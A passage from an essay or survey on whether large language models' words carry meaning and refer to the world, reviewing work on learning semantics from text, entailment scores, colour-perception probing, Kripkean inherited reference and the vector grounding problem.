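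Truth conditions are a more serious difficulty. Knowing what a sentence means seems to involve knowing what would make it true, and the inferences between sentences may not determine that. Suppose a text contains only the sentences "Dresden is east of Paris" and "Warsaw is east of Dresden". A reader could take "east" to mean west, "Paris" to mean Warsaw and "Warsaw" to mean Paris. Both sentences would still be true, and every inference between them would still hold. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related point that even inferentialism, the theory that an expression's meaning lies in the inferences it supports, needs to tie meanings to some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat".

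Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, like colour. On their account, the octopus has a concept of a coconut that doesn't include what the fruit looks like, much as people had a concept of water before they knew it was H<sub>2</sub>O.

### What a text's assertions reveal

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) offers one way to make the dispute precise. It considers a learner that can ask for *assertions*, which tell it whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A unit test does this when it confirms that 2 + 6 equals 8, and English sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" do something similar. The learner may ask a finite number of questions about each expression and must then produce an internal representation of it. A second program, which cannot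 ask anything, uses the representations of two expressions to decide, for each context where both can occur, whether they have the same value. If it always decides correctly, the learner has *emulated* the language's meaning.

Their positive result covers languages that are *strongly transparent*, meaning that every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Simple arithmetic is an example. In the proof, the learner represents 2 + 6 by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asking whether each has the same value as 2 + 6. It stops at the first match, "8", and records that string's position in the list. It will record the same position for 4 + 4 and a different one for 3 + 6, so it can tell whether any two expressions have the same value by comparing their positions, without finding out that "8" has anything to do with eight apples.

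Without strong transparency, emulation can be impossible. For example, each programming language in a family could have its own secret number *m*, which may be infinite. Every program contains an ordinary number *n* and an expression that is true if *n* is less than *m*. The learner can ask whether this expression equals "True" when *n* is 5, or 500. If *m* is infinite, the answer is always yes. But the learner can ask only finitely many questions, and if the largest *n* it asks about is 500, it can't rule out that *m* is 501. It would then form the same representations for both languages, although for *n* = 501 the expression is true if *m* is infinite and false if *m* is 501. So no learner can emulate every language in the family.

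In this example, someone who could run the programs would get stuck at the same point as someone learning from text. She would see "True" or "False" for one value of *n* at a time, which is exactly what an assertion reveals. Both learners fail because they must give perfect answers about infinitely many cases from a finite number of observations, a standard people don't meet for English either. Merrill and colleagues present the example as a limit on learning from text, but they acknowledge that their definition allows no errors and that they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

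In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on real networks. They trained a small model with GPT-2's design on 819 million sequences, each stating that two formulas of propositional logic have the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where T is true and F is false. None of the sequences directly equated a formula with T or F. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the network's internal activity whether two new formulas had the same value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time, compared with about 50%, or chance, for a probe on an untrained network. When they changed the language so that a symbol's value could depend on the rest of the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

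The network's success also depended on the text containing evidence of what "=" means. With the equations alone, the probe did no better than chance. It reached 92.7% when the text also stated that each formula equals itself, and 98.8% when every equation also appeared with its sides swapped. In English, meanings often depend on context. A person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, even though both are Venus. Wu and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 model and BERT, another early language model, represented this kind of context-dependence poorly. Those models are now very old, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones.

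### Entailment from probabilities

Ordinary text contains few explicit equations, but it might reveal other relations between meanings. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, start with imaginary speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For text by such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

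$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

so that after saying *x*, a speaker is as likely to go on to *y* as to repeat *x*. Suppose every speaker has ten sentences to choose from. Anyone who has just said "John has at least two cats" also believes that he has at least one, so she is as likely to say that next as to repeat herself, with a probability of 1/10 for each. The reverse fails. If half the people who say "John has at least one cat" think he has exactly one, the chance that "John has at least two cats" comes next is only 1/20.

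Real speakers try to be informative and brief. Someone who has said "I have two cats" will hardly add "I have a cat". For idealized speakers of this kind, Merrill and colleagues derive a slightly longer test:

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} - \log\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

The first fraction compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping after *x*. The second compares saying *y* twice with saying it once. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself, and the score is zero. Anyone who knew the exact probabilities could therefore identify entailments without looking at the world. But Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would require a corpus of about 10<sup>10</sup> sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as much for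 ten-word sentences.

A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence nobody has written, so Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* On several standard collections, the scores distinguished entailed sentences from others clearly better than chance, and models that predicted text better also distinguished them better. But entailed sentences had higher scores than the others on these collections, the opposite of what was predicted. The scores matched the prediction only in some special cases, such as sentences built with "and" and "or".

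The likely reason is that people repeat themselves much more than the idealized speakers do. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, while the theory would allow at most about 0.005%. Many of these sentences were repetitions for emphasis (one reviewer complained of a lemon in a beer and added that it was not an orange), and many others were summaries or conclusions. The results are good evidence that next-word probabilities carry information about entailment, but they do not confirm the theorem's explanation of why they do. Shared vocabulary could also explain part of the effect. Bender and Koller cite earlier work in which BERT did well on one of the same collections by relying on overlapping words.

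Even a perfect result would not show that a model can connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts, because entailment relates sentences to other sentences. In the example of the three cities, the misreading of "east" preserves every entailment.

### The ambiguity barrier

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) turns this kind of misreading into a general argument against language models. He describes a language as a one-to-one mapping between a set of concepts *K* and a vocabulary *W*. The concepts and their relations make some words more likely than others in each context, which gives a huge table *P* of conditional probabilities. People learn all four, whereas a language model is given *W* and learns only *P*.

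Suppose a second community, such as intelligent ants, lives in a very different world and has concepts *K′* that share nothing with human ones. Nissani argues from the principle "what exists, is possible". A set of *N* concepts and the table *P* both exist, so the ants could have a set of the same size and a table approximately equal to *P*. They could also use the same words, since words are arbitrary. A model trained on *P* then could not determine whether a word refers to a human concept or an entirely different ant concept. Nissani concludes that the model's words are "totally detached from their concepts".

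The step about *P* does not follow. The fact that human concepts produce this table shows only that human concepts can produce it. The dispute is over whether completely different concepts could produce the same table. On Nissani's account, relations among concepts shape the table, so to produce it the ants' concepts would have to be related to one another in nearly the same ways, across the whole vocabulary. Their "three" would have to follow "two", be the number of sides of whatever they call a "triangle", and give "nine" when multiplied by itself. It is hard to see what would make this a different concept from three, and a conceptual-role theorist would say that it is the same one.

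Small bodies of text are ambiguous, as the example of the three cities shows, but each added relation rules out some of the possible readings. If the text also says that the sun rises in the east and that Paris is nearer the Atlantic than Warsaw is, the mirror-image reading works only if the reader also reinterprets "rises" or "Atlantic". A thought experiment can't determine how many readings would remain after trillions of words.

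A philosophical version of the worry, harder to dismiss, draws on the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 point that any collection with enough members can be arranged into any structure if the relations can be chosen freely. Having the same structure as the world would then be trivial. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that the relations inside a network can't be chosen freely, because the network's computations fix how near one vector is to another, and that these distances match relations in the world that people recognize, such as one thing being a kind of another.

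Nissani's argument might also rule out human understanding, since a very different world could in principle cause the same nerve pulses in a brain. A defender can answer that human concepts are about this world because this world caused them. But this world also caused the text that language models learn from, and some philosophers argue that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote that text.

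### Colours and directions

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, thinks researchers should study models' internal representations to see whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents this as one of three main replies to the sceptics, along with conceptual roles and inherited reference. Colour is a good test because researchers have precisely measured how people perceive it.

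Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used 330 colour samples that 51 English speakers had each named. They kept the 18 most common names and placed every colour in a three-dimensional space where distance corresponds to perceived difference. Then they put the names into simple sentences ("the skirt is red") and extracted the vectors that BERT and two similar models, all trained only on text, produced for the names.

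The more convincing of the two tests used a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, to measure whether names with similar vectors also stood for similar colours. BERT reached 0.24 and ELECTRA 0.23, at their best layers. These correlations are real but modest, and simpler methods came close. FastText, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, also scored 0.23, and one table of which words occur near each other scored 0.17.

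The other test deserves less weight than the first, although its results look more impressive initially. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the vectors to the colour space and measured how much of the variation in new samples it explained, beyond a control with shuffled colours. The language models scored up to 0.78. But the vector for each sample was an average of the vectors for the names people had given it, and those names had usually appeared in the data used to fit the map. Even 18 arbitrary vectors might do fairly well under these conditions, which could be why fastText and the word counts scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The first test does not have this problem.

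In a 2022 study, Roma Patel and Pavlick tested directions as well as colours. They showed models what a word such as "left" meant in a small grid drawn with text characters, then checked whether the models could use a related word such as "right" in a similar grid. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, GPT-3, could often extend the few examples to words it had not been shown. Piantadosi and Hill think this suggests that the model already had the right relations among the words and needed only a few fixed points to attach them to the world. A few fixed points would also settle which way "east" goes in the example of the three cities.

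Plain colour names may be an easy case. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colours with names invented by internet users, such as "mathematically perfect purple". The models' text vectors generally matched colour space poorly, and the match worsened as the names became more subjective. Yet given ten examples, the same models could often complete a comparison such as "Rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper" with "darker", even for highly subjective names. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models retain some structure learned through language but cannot translate it into colours. However, a model that simply favoured common words such as "darker" and "lighter" might also do well at these comparisons.

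Søgaard reviews later studies that went beyond colour. Researchers lined up the vectors of text models with those of models for other languages, vision models that had never seen text, and databases of facts. If two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape, a few known pairs are enough to rotate one onto the other, and sometimes no pairs are needed. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries this way from separate English and foreign texts, a development that Bender and Koller said could be a problem for their argument. The work on vision comes close to their test with unlinked text and photographs, although matching words to kinds of image shows much less than counting the jumping dogs in a picture would. Comparisons with brain scans are less reliable because, as Søgaard notes, several of those studies used poor measures of success.

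### Inferential and referential meaning

Søgaard argues that much of this dispute comes from using one word for two things. *Inferential* meaning concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. *Referential* meaning connects words to things in the world. He finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth of his own:

| Position | Do language models have inferential meaning? | Do they have referential meaning? |
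|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because their internal structure matches the world's |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because their words come from a community that uses them to refer |
| 5 | Yes | Only chatbots do, because they have learned from human feedback |
| 6 (Søgaard's own) | Yes | Yes, for both of the reasons in positions 3 and 4 |

He assigns Searle, along with Bender and Koller, to position 1, and Piantadosi and Hill to position 2. He thinks the two positions are closer than they look. Since memorization cannot explain all the correct inferences that language models draw, he suspects that people who say models have no semantics mean that they have no *referential* semantics. That fits Bender and Koller, who grant that models capture similarity of meaning but call it only a weak reflection of actual meaning.

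If premise (2) is about inferential meaning, it is false, or at least far too strong, since Merrill's theorems, the logic experiment and the entailment scores all show that text reveals relations between meanings. Most of this evidence does not refute the premise if it is about reference, so the map-and-territory objection has to rely on that reading.

The alignment studies are Søgaard's main reason for going beyond position 2. He distinguishes *weak* referential meaning, a match between a model's vectors and some other representation of the world, from *strong* referential meaning, a connection to the world itself. He claims experimental support only for the weak kind. A critic can object that even the weak kind appears only when researchers fit a mapping from one set of vectors to the other, and that until then nothing connects the octopus's word "coconut" to coconuts. Søgaard answers that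 the structure was already there, that the network uses it to make its predictions, and that networks whose structure matches better also perform better. So the octopus would be like someone with an accurate map of an unnamed city who still needs outside information, perhaps only a single street sign, to work out where she is.

Søgaard's case against position 5 is less persuasive. He imagines a base model so good at conversation that training on human feedback changes none of its weights. The chatbot and the base model would then be identical, yet under position 5 only one of them, and only some of their many copies, would refer to anything. Søgaard calls this absurd. But anyone who makes causal history part of understanding has already accepted that two identical systems can differ in what they understand, as with the AI therapist that knows Alex but has never met Alex B.

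## Whether a model's words refer to things in the world

Some philosophers argue that a language model's words refer to things because the people who wrote its training text used the same words to refer to those things. If they are right, premise (2) of the map-and-territory objection is false even when read as a claim about reference. Their argument relies on a theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s.

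### Luke and Peano

A name can refer to someone who doesn't fit the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) illustrate this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with a logic student called Luke. All he has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is one sentence, which credits Peano with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that, but Luke believes the sentence and texts it to a friend. His message is false because it is about Peano. If names referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and the message would be true.

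Kripke explained reference by a name's history. Someone first names a thing, in what Kripke called a baptism. Other people learn the name from that person and pass it on until it reaches Luke. Luke's word refers to Peano because this chain of uses leads back to Peano, whatever Luke believes about him. Real words often have more complicated origins than a single baptism, but the idea is the same.

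Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of thing. He imagined a Twin Earth exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is made of XYZ instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people in both places would have had the same beliefs about "water", but they would have been referring to different liquids, because the history of the word involved a different liquid in each place. He also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches, even though she relies on experts to say which trees those are.

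On this theory, a speaker can refer to something without having seen it, being able to recognize it, or believing anything substantial and true about it.

### Inherited reference

Mandelkern and Linzen then imagine a language model that trains on the sentence Luke read and also outputs that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. They compare it with ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell out the same claim in the sand but isn't about anyone. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but his words refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to him. A model has never met Peano or tasted an apple, but that doesn't settle whether its words refer. Its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use", and those histories can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them.

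This is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. They argue that a model cannot *learn* from text how words relate to things, and Luke hasn't learned who Peano was either. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a word can *have* that relation even if its user hasn't learned it. Their view also addresses the example of the three cities, in which a reader could take "east" to mean west without making any sentence false. The history of the word rules out that reading, even though the text alone does not.

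The argument depends on whether a language model can count as a member of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen treat its fluent conversation as some evidence that it can, but they don't claim to have shown this. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact, and gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably agree that Izzy could refer to Peano. A critic can accept this and still deny that models can, because Izzy has a human brain and wants to get out. But the example suggests that isolation from the world doesn't by itself prevent reference.

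The argument also works better for some words than for others. Baggio and Murphy object that the theory covers only a narrow class of expressions and that "I" and "here" are a problem for models. A chain of earlier uses can't determine which place a chatbot means by "here", because that depends on where the speaker is.

### The argument that models' outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue the opposite. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

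Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about meaning with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally think she means that kind of bat, and on that reading she is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them.

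These cases show only that a speaker's intention determines which of a word's existing meanings applies, not that an unambiguous word would mean nothing without an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. They say that marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and that the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention settles which variety of English she is using. This doesn't easily show that every use of a word needs an intention. Human intentions surely helped to set up the conventions of English, but defenders of inherited reference deny that each later user needs a further intention to rely on those conventions.

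Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, since requiring a conscious thought about conventions would rule out children. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her sentence is about an animal because the animal concept led her to speak.

They give several reasons why a language model cannot have even implicit intentions. Its tokenizer splits text by how often strings occur, not by what they mean. The network turns "bat" into the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. The same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language. Developers train the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and says so,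 whereas a model calculates probabilities and picks each token partly at random.

The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the network, because later layers adjust it to fit the context. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intentions, the question should be whether a network has separate internal states for the two kinds of bat, and whether those states lead it to write what it does. Researchers can investigate this by examining and changing the states. The point about training to predict tokens comes close to the redescription fallacy. The point about proteins may prove too much, since nerve pulses aren't labelled as language either.

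Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's outputs can be meaningless and still useful, because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning a bat, readers think of the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant. On this view, readers can learn something true even though, strictly speaking, the chatbot has told them nothing.

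### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Kripke himself seems to support Hattiangadi and Schoubye. He wrote that people who pick up a name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so they have not borrowed the name's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be slight enough for a child to have, and they leave open whether models have it too.

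Other philosophers think models can refer to things without intending to. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Kripke's theory to argue that models' names have their usual reference. As Millière and Buckner explain his view, Kripke required speakers to have an intention so that later uses of a name would continue earlier ones. A network built to reproduce the patterns in its training text continues those uses by design, without any mental states.

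Jessica Pepp drops the requirement for people as well. In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), she argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on, citing cases in which people refer to something involuntarily and children's competence with language. In her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes between the meaning that words get from the beliefs and intentions of the person producing them and the meaning they get from the language itself. She argues that human speech has both kinds, while a model's output has only the second. Emma Borg similarly thinks that a model's sentences have their standard content because the model defers to the linguistic community, but that the model lacks the "original intentionality" needed for agency or conscious understanding.

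Kripke's condition distinguishes someone who continues an old use of a name from someone who starts a new one. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, then asks which battle the emperor Napoleon lost in 1815. If the chatbot recommends insects and then answers "Waterloo", it has distinguished the two uses. That doesn't prove that it has an intention, but something in it is serving the function that Kripke assigned to an intention. This favours Koch's reply over Pepp's, because repetition alone would not distinguish the uses. If repetition were enough for reference, a real parrot that copied "Napoleon" from its owner might refer to the emperor too.

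Some philosophers accept that the outputs mean something but doubt that Kripke's chains are the reason. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial". In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) argues that the chains don't extend to ChatGPT, because it lacks the intention to refer, but that its sentences can still be true or false. His subtitle attributes this to "design intention".

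### Libraries and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether language models could be like libraries, which contain words that refer to things but have no intentions of their own. They develop the view of Gopnik and others that models are cultural technologies, and call it "bibliotechnism". On this view, the word "Shakespeare" in a biographer's manuscript has *basic* reference, because a person with beliefs and intentions wrote it. The same word in a photocopy has *derivative* reference, which it gets from the original. The copy would still refer to Shakespeare even if no one intended to make it, for example if a loose page blew into a malfunctioning photocopier.

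Unlike a photocopier, however, a language model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald approach this difficulty through simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a body of text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare, but if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the string as a whole would be meaningless, because the words came together only by luck. Another program takes a sentence and swaps the names in it. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new, false and meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

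A language model needs to preserve more than the grammar of its training text, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it also preserves *intelligibility*. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

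Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model is sensitive only to statistics. They point out that if the writers of the training text had spoken English\*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings, the network would have learned the same weights and produced the same output. But a photocopier would also have made the same copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* if she had written it in English\*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy means what Carson meant, so a process can pass on meaning even if it would have produced the same marks in either case. They make a better objection when they remark that copying preserves meaning only if it doesn't change the text too much, because a language model rearranges its sources completely.

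Invented names are a harder problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the model couldn't have inherited the reference. They also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of text characters and name its parts, but they assume models can do this without testing it.

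To save the library view, someone would have to find a human intention elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four people who might supply it:

- The raters in post-training might, but they expect that base models can do the task nearly as well.
- The developers might, but two teams could build the same network for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's network produced meaningful names.
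- The user might, but a random process could generate the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer.
- The reader might, which they find the most promising idea, but a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has blown into the sand.

They argue that it is simpler to say the model *intends* the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should count the invented names as some evidence that models have intentions. If models do have intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument would fail. Pepp suggests something more modest, a primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind.

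The example is weaker than it looks because much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. A model that writes one token at a time could produce such a description without having selected either man. It would help to show whether it had if the model were asked many times, from the same point in the conversation, who Marion Starlight was. If the answers varied, there would be little reason to say the name referred to anyone.

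### An information link and a history of selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) look inside the network instead. They ask how its vectors could be about things in the world without human interpreters giving them meaning. Their answer, which draws on theories of how brain states come to be about things, has two conditions.

The first condition is an information link. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in view usually make them fire, and the brain uses that information. But information alone doesn't allow for mistakes. If both flies and bees trigger a neural state in a frog, the state carries information about flies-or-bees, so it would seem to be correct whichever insect triggers it.

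The second condition, a history of selection, makes mistakes possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals alive. Evolution or learning can likewise give an internal state the function of detecting something. The edge neurons' function is to detect edges, so they misrepresent what is there when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that language models easily meet the condition about information, although the models' link to the world depends on human writers. Most people's link to enriched uranium also depends on other people, and they can still think and talk about it.

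The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining selects whatever helps to predict the next token, which seems unrelated to uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one, and developers adjust the network to make the preferred answers more likely. The adjustments will strengthen internal states that carry information about the facts, *because* they carry it. Those states thereby acquire the function of tracking the facts, and they fail to perform it when the model makes something up. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can do this in narrow domains such as the moves of a board game.

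But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake about the length of a river, training will reinforce the mistake. So it is unclear whether the selected states have the function of tracking facts or of tracking raters' opinions, much as it was unclear whether the frog's state was about flies or flies-or-bees. The argument is more convincing when a program checks the answers, for example by running the code a model has written, because the reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But such checks mostly cover programming and mathematics, and the map-and-territory objection is mainly about the empirical world.

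Another objection, from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, is that it would be odd if post-training made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since post-training is a relatively marginal procedure and base models are already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's impressiveness is a separate question from whether its states are about anything, since many simple animals have internal states that are about things.

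They also accept the kind of consequence that Søgaard calls absurd. On their view, if a network had only been pretrained but by chance had the same weights as a post-trained one, its states would lack any functions that the other network's states got from post-training. A network that got those weights by chance, without any training, would have no states that were about anything.

### Cameras and robot bodies

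Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things in the world, though people often suggest that either would give the model the contact with the world that it lacks. If post-training on text can meet both conditions, the model doesn't need a camera or a body. Adding one wouldn't be enough, because linking a word to an image only links one representation to another and doesn't explain what makes the image about anything.

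Coelho Mollo and Millière give two examples. CLIP is a network that learned to match photographs with their captions. The photographs carry information about the world, but training rewarded CLIP only for correct matches, so they doubt that its states acquired the function of tracking anything else. SayCan is a robot in which a language model breaks a spoken request into simple actions. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so having a body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Systems such as RT-2 are different because their developers trained the network itself on robot actions, so success in the physical world helps select its internal states.

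The SayCan example is convincing, but the treatment of CLIP seems too strict. A network can hardly match thousands of unfamiliar dog photographs with the right captions unless some of its states respond to dogs. If predicting the moves of a board game can select states that track the board, matching captions to photographs can probably select states that track dogs.

### Solving the problem or getting around it

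Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics, to diagram how a person and a model arrive at claims about the world. Only the person's side includes an arrow for direct experience of the world. People who had seen snow and visited Paris connected words to things, and the model exploits the results, which Floridi and colleagues call "epistemic parasitism". They say that when a model outputs a sentence about Paris, its human readers supply the connection to the city.

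They also use the diagram to define reliability. Let *h* be a person's situation, including what she wants to know. An answer is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

where $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's answer and $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable sources. Anything outside the human set counts as a hallucination. An airline's chatbot that invents a refund policy fails this test, but so would a chatbot that stated a truth nobody could have drawn from the existing sources.

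A model's false statements are not evidence that its words fail to refer, although Floridi and colleagues regard hallucinations as an inevitable result of the lack of grounding. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" is false only if "the Eiffel Tower" refers to the tower in Paris, just as Luke's message is false only because it is about Peano.

Floridi and colleagues chose to leave the arrow out of the diagram, so the mathematics can't establish that its absence matters. They use the missing arrow to argue against Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if a model's states track things in the world, they do so only through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connection runs through people, but they hold that a borrowed connection is still a connection, and the example of uranium supports them. Floridi and colleagues can answer that a person who borrows the word "uranium" has seen and handled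 plenty of other things. That does distinguish the reader in the Portuguese village from a language model, but it doesn't show that borrowed words fail to refer.

Floridi and colleagues extend their claim to cameras and robots because pixels and sensor readings are only more representations. By that standard, the signals from a human retina are only representations too, so they have to say what people have that these systems lack. They mention conscious experience and responsibility, since someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France can be asked for her reasons and blamed if she is wrong. These may well be required for knowing something or making a sincere assertion, but they are too demanding as requirements for reference. Luke refers to Peano even though he has no experience of him and could give only a very poor reason for what he said.

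### Referring without understanding

A speaker can refer to something while understanding little about it. Luke refers to Peano but understands almost nothing about him, and someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still ask a gardener for a beech. Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on whether language models understand anything, but point out that edge neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. Lederman and Mahowald are open to the idea that models don't understand anything, and note that photocopiers produce meaningful words without understanding them.

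So premise (2) could be false about reference, and the map-and-territory objection's conclusion could still be true. A critic who gave up the premise would have to say what understanding requires beyond reference, such as an accurate model of the thing or the ability to deal with it in new situations. If reference can be inherited, Bender and Koller's octopus refers to coconuts when it uses the word "coconut", but it still can't pick one out from a pile of other objects.

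## Whether predicting text produces a model of the world

Many machine-learning researchers reject premise (3) of the map-and-territory objection, that a language model acquires a model of text and not of the world. They argue that a network can predict text well only by modelling whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He agreed that the network learns statistics, but thought it could compress them only by working out what in the world produces them. That includes people's thoughts and feelings, so he would accept part of Sutton's later point that language models model people.

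Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, accepts the description of language models as "autocomplete" but says that training a network to be really good at predicting the next word is "actually forcing it to understand". According to R&D World, Hinton built a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and he regards today's models as the best available account of how people understand language.

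In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) objects that a lot of good autocompletion takes little understanding. In research meetings, a colleague's problem reminds him of an older one and he talks about that, often usefully. Thinking a problem through feels different to him and takes deliberate effort to start. His objection is a good one for text that association can complete, but weaker for text that requires more than association, such as the last line of a long calculation.

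Some text is also much harder to predict than to write. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Its author can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a reader who sees 8,633 has to factor it to predict what comes next. The results section of a scientific paper is also harder to predict than to write, because the scientists only had to report what happened. Yudkowsky concludes that training on text keeps rewarding models for improving beyond the ability of the people who wrote it. This is a claim about the task, and he says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers.

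### A ball in one of two boxes

The argument can be made exact. For a given context *x*, let *P* be the true probabilities of the next token and *Q* the network's. The network's average loss is

$$-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ln Q(y \mid x) \;=\; H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The first term, *H*, is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The second, *D*, is the divergence of the network's probabilities from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two match. Training can't change the entropy, so it can only reduce the divergence.

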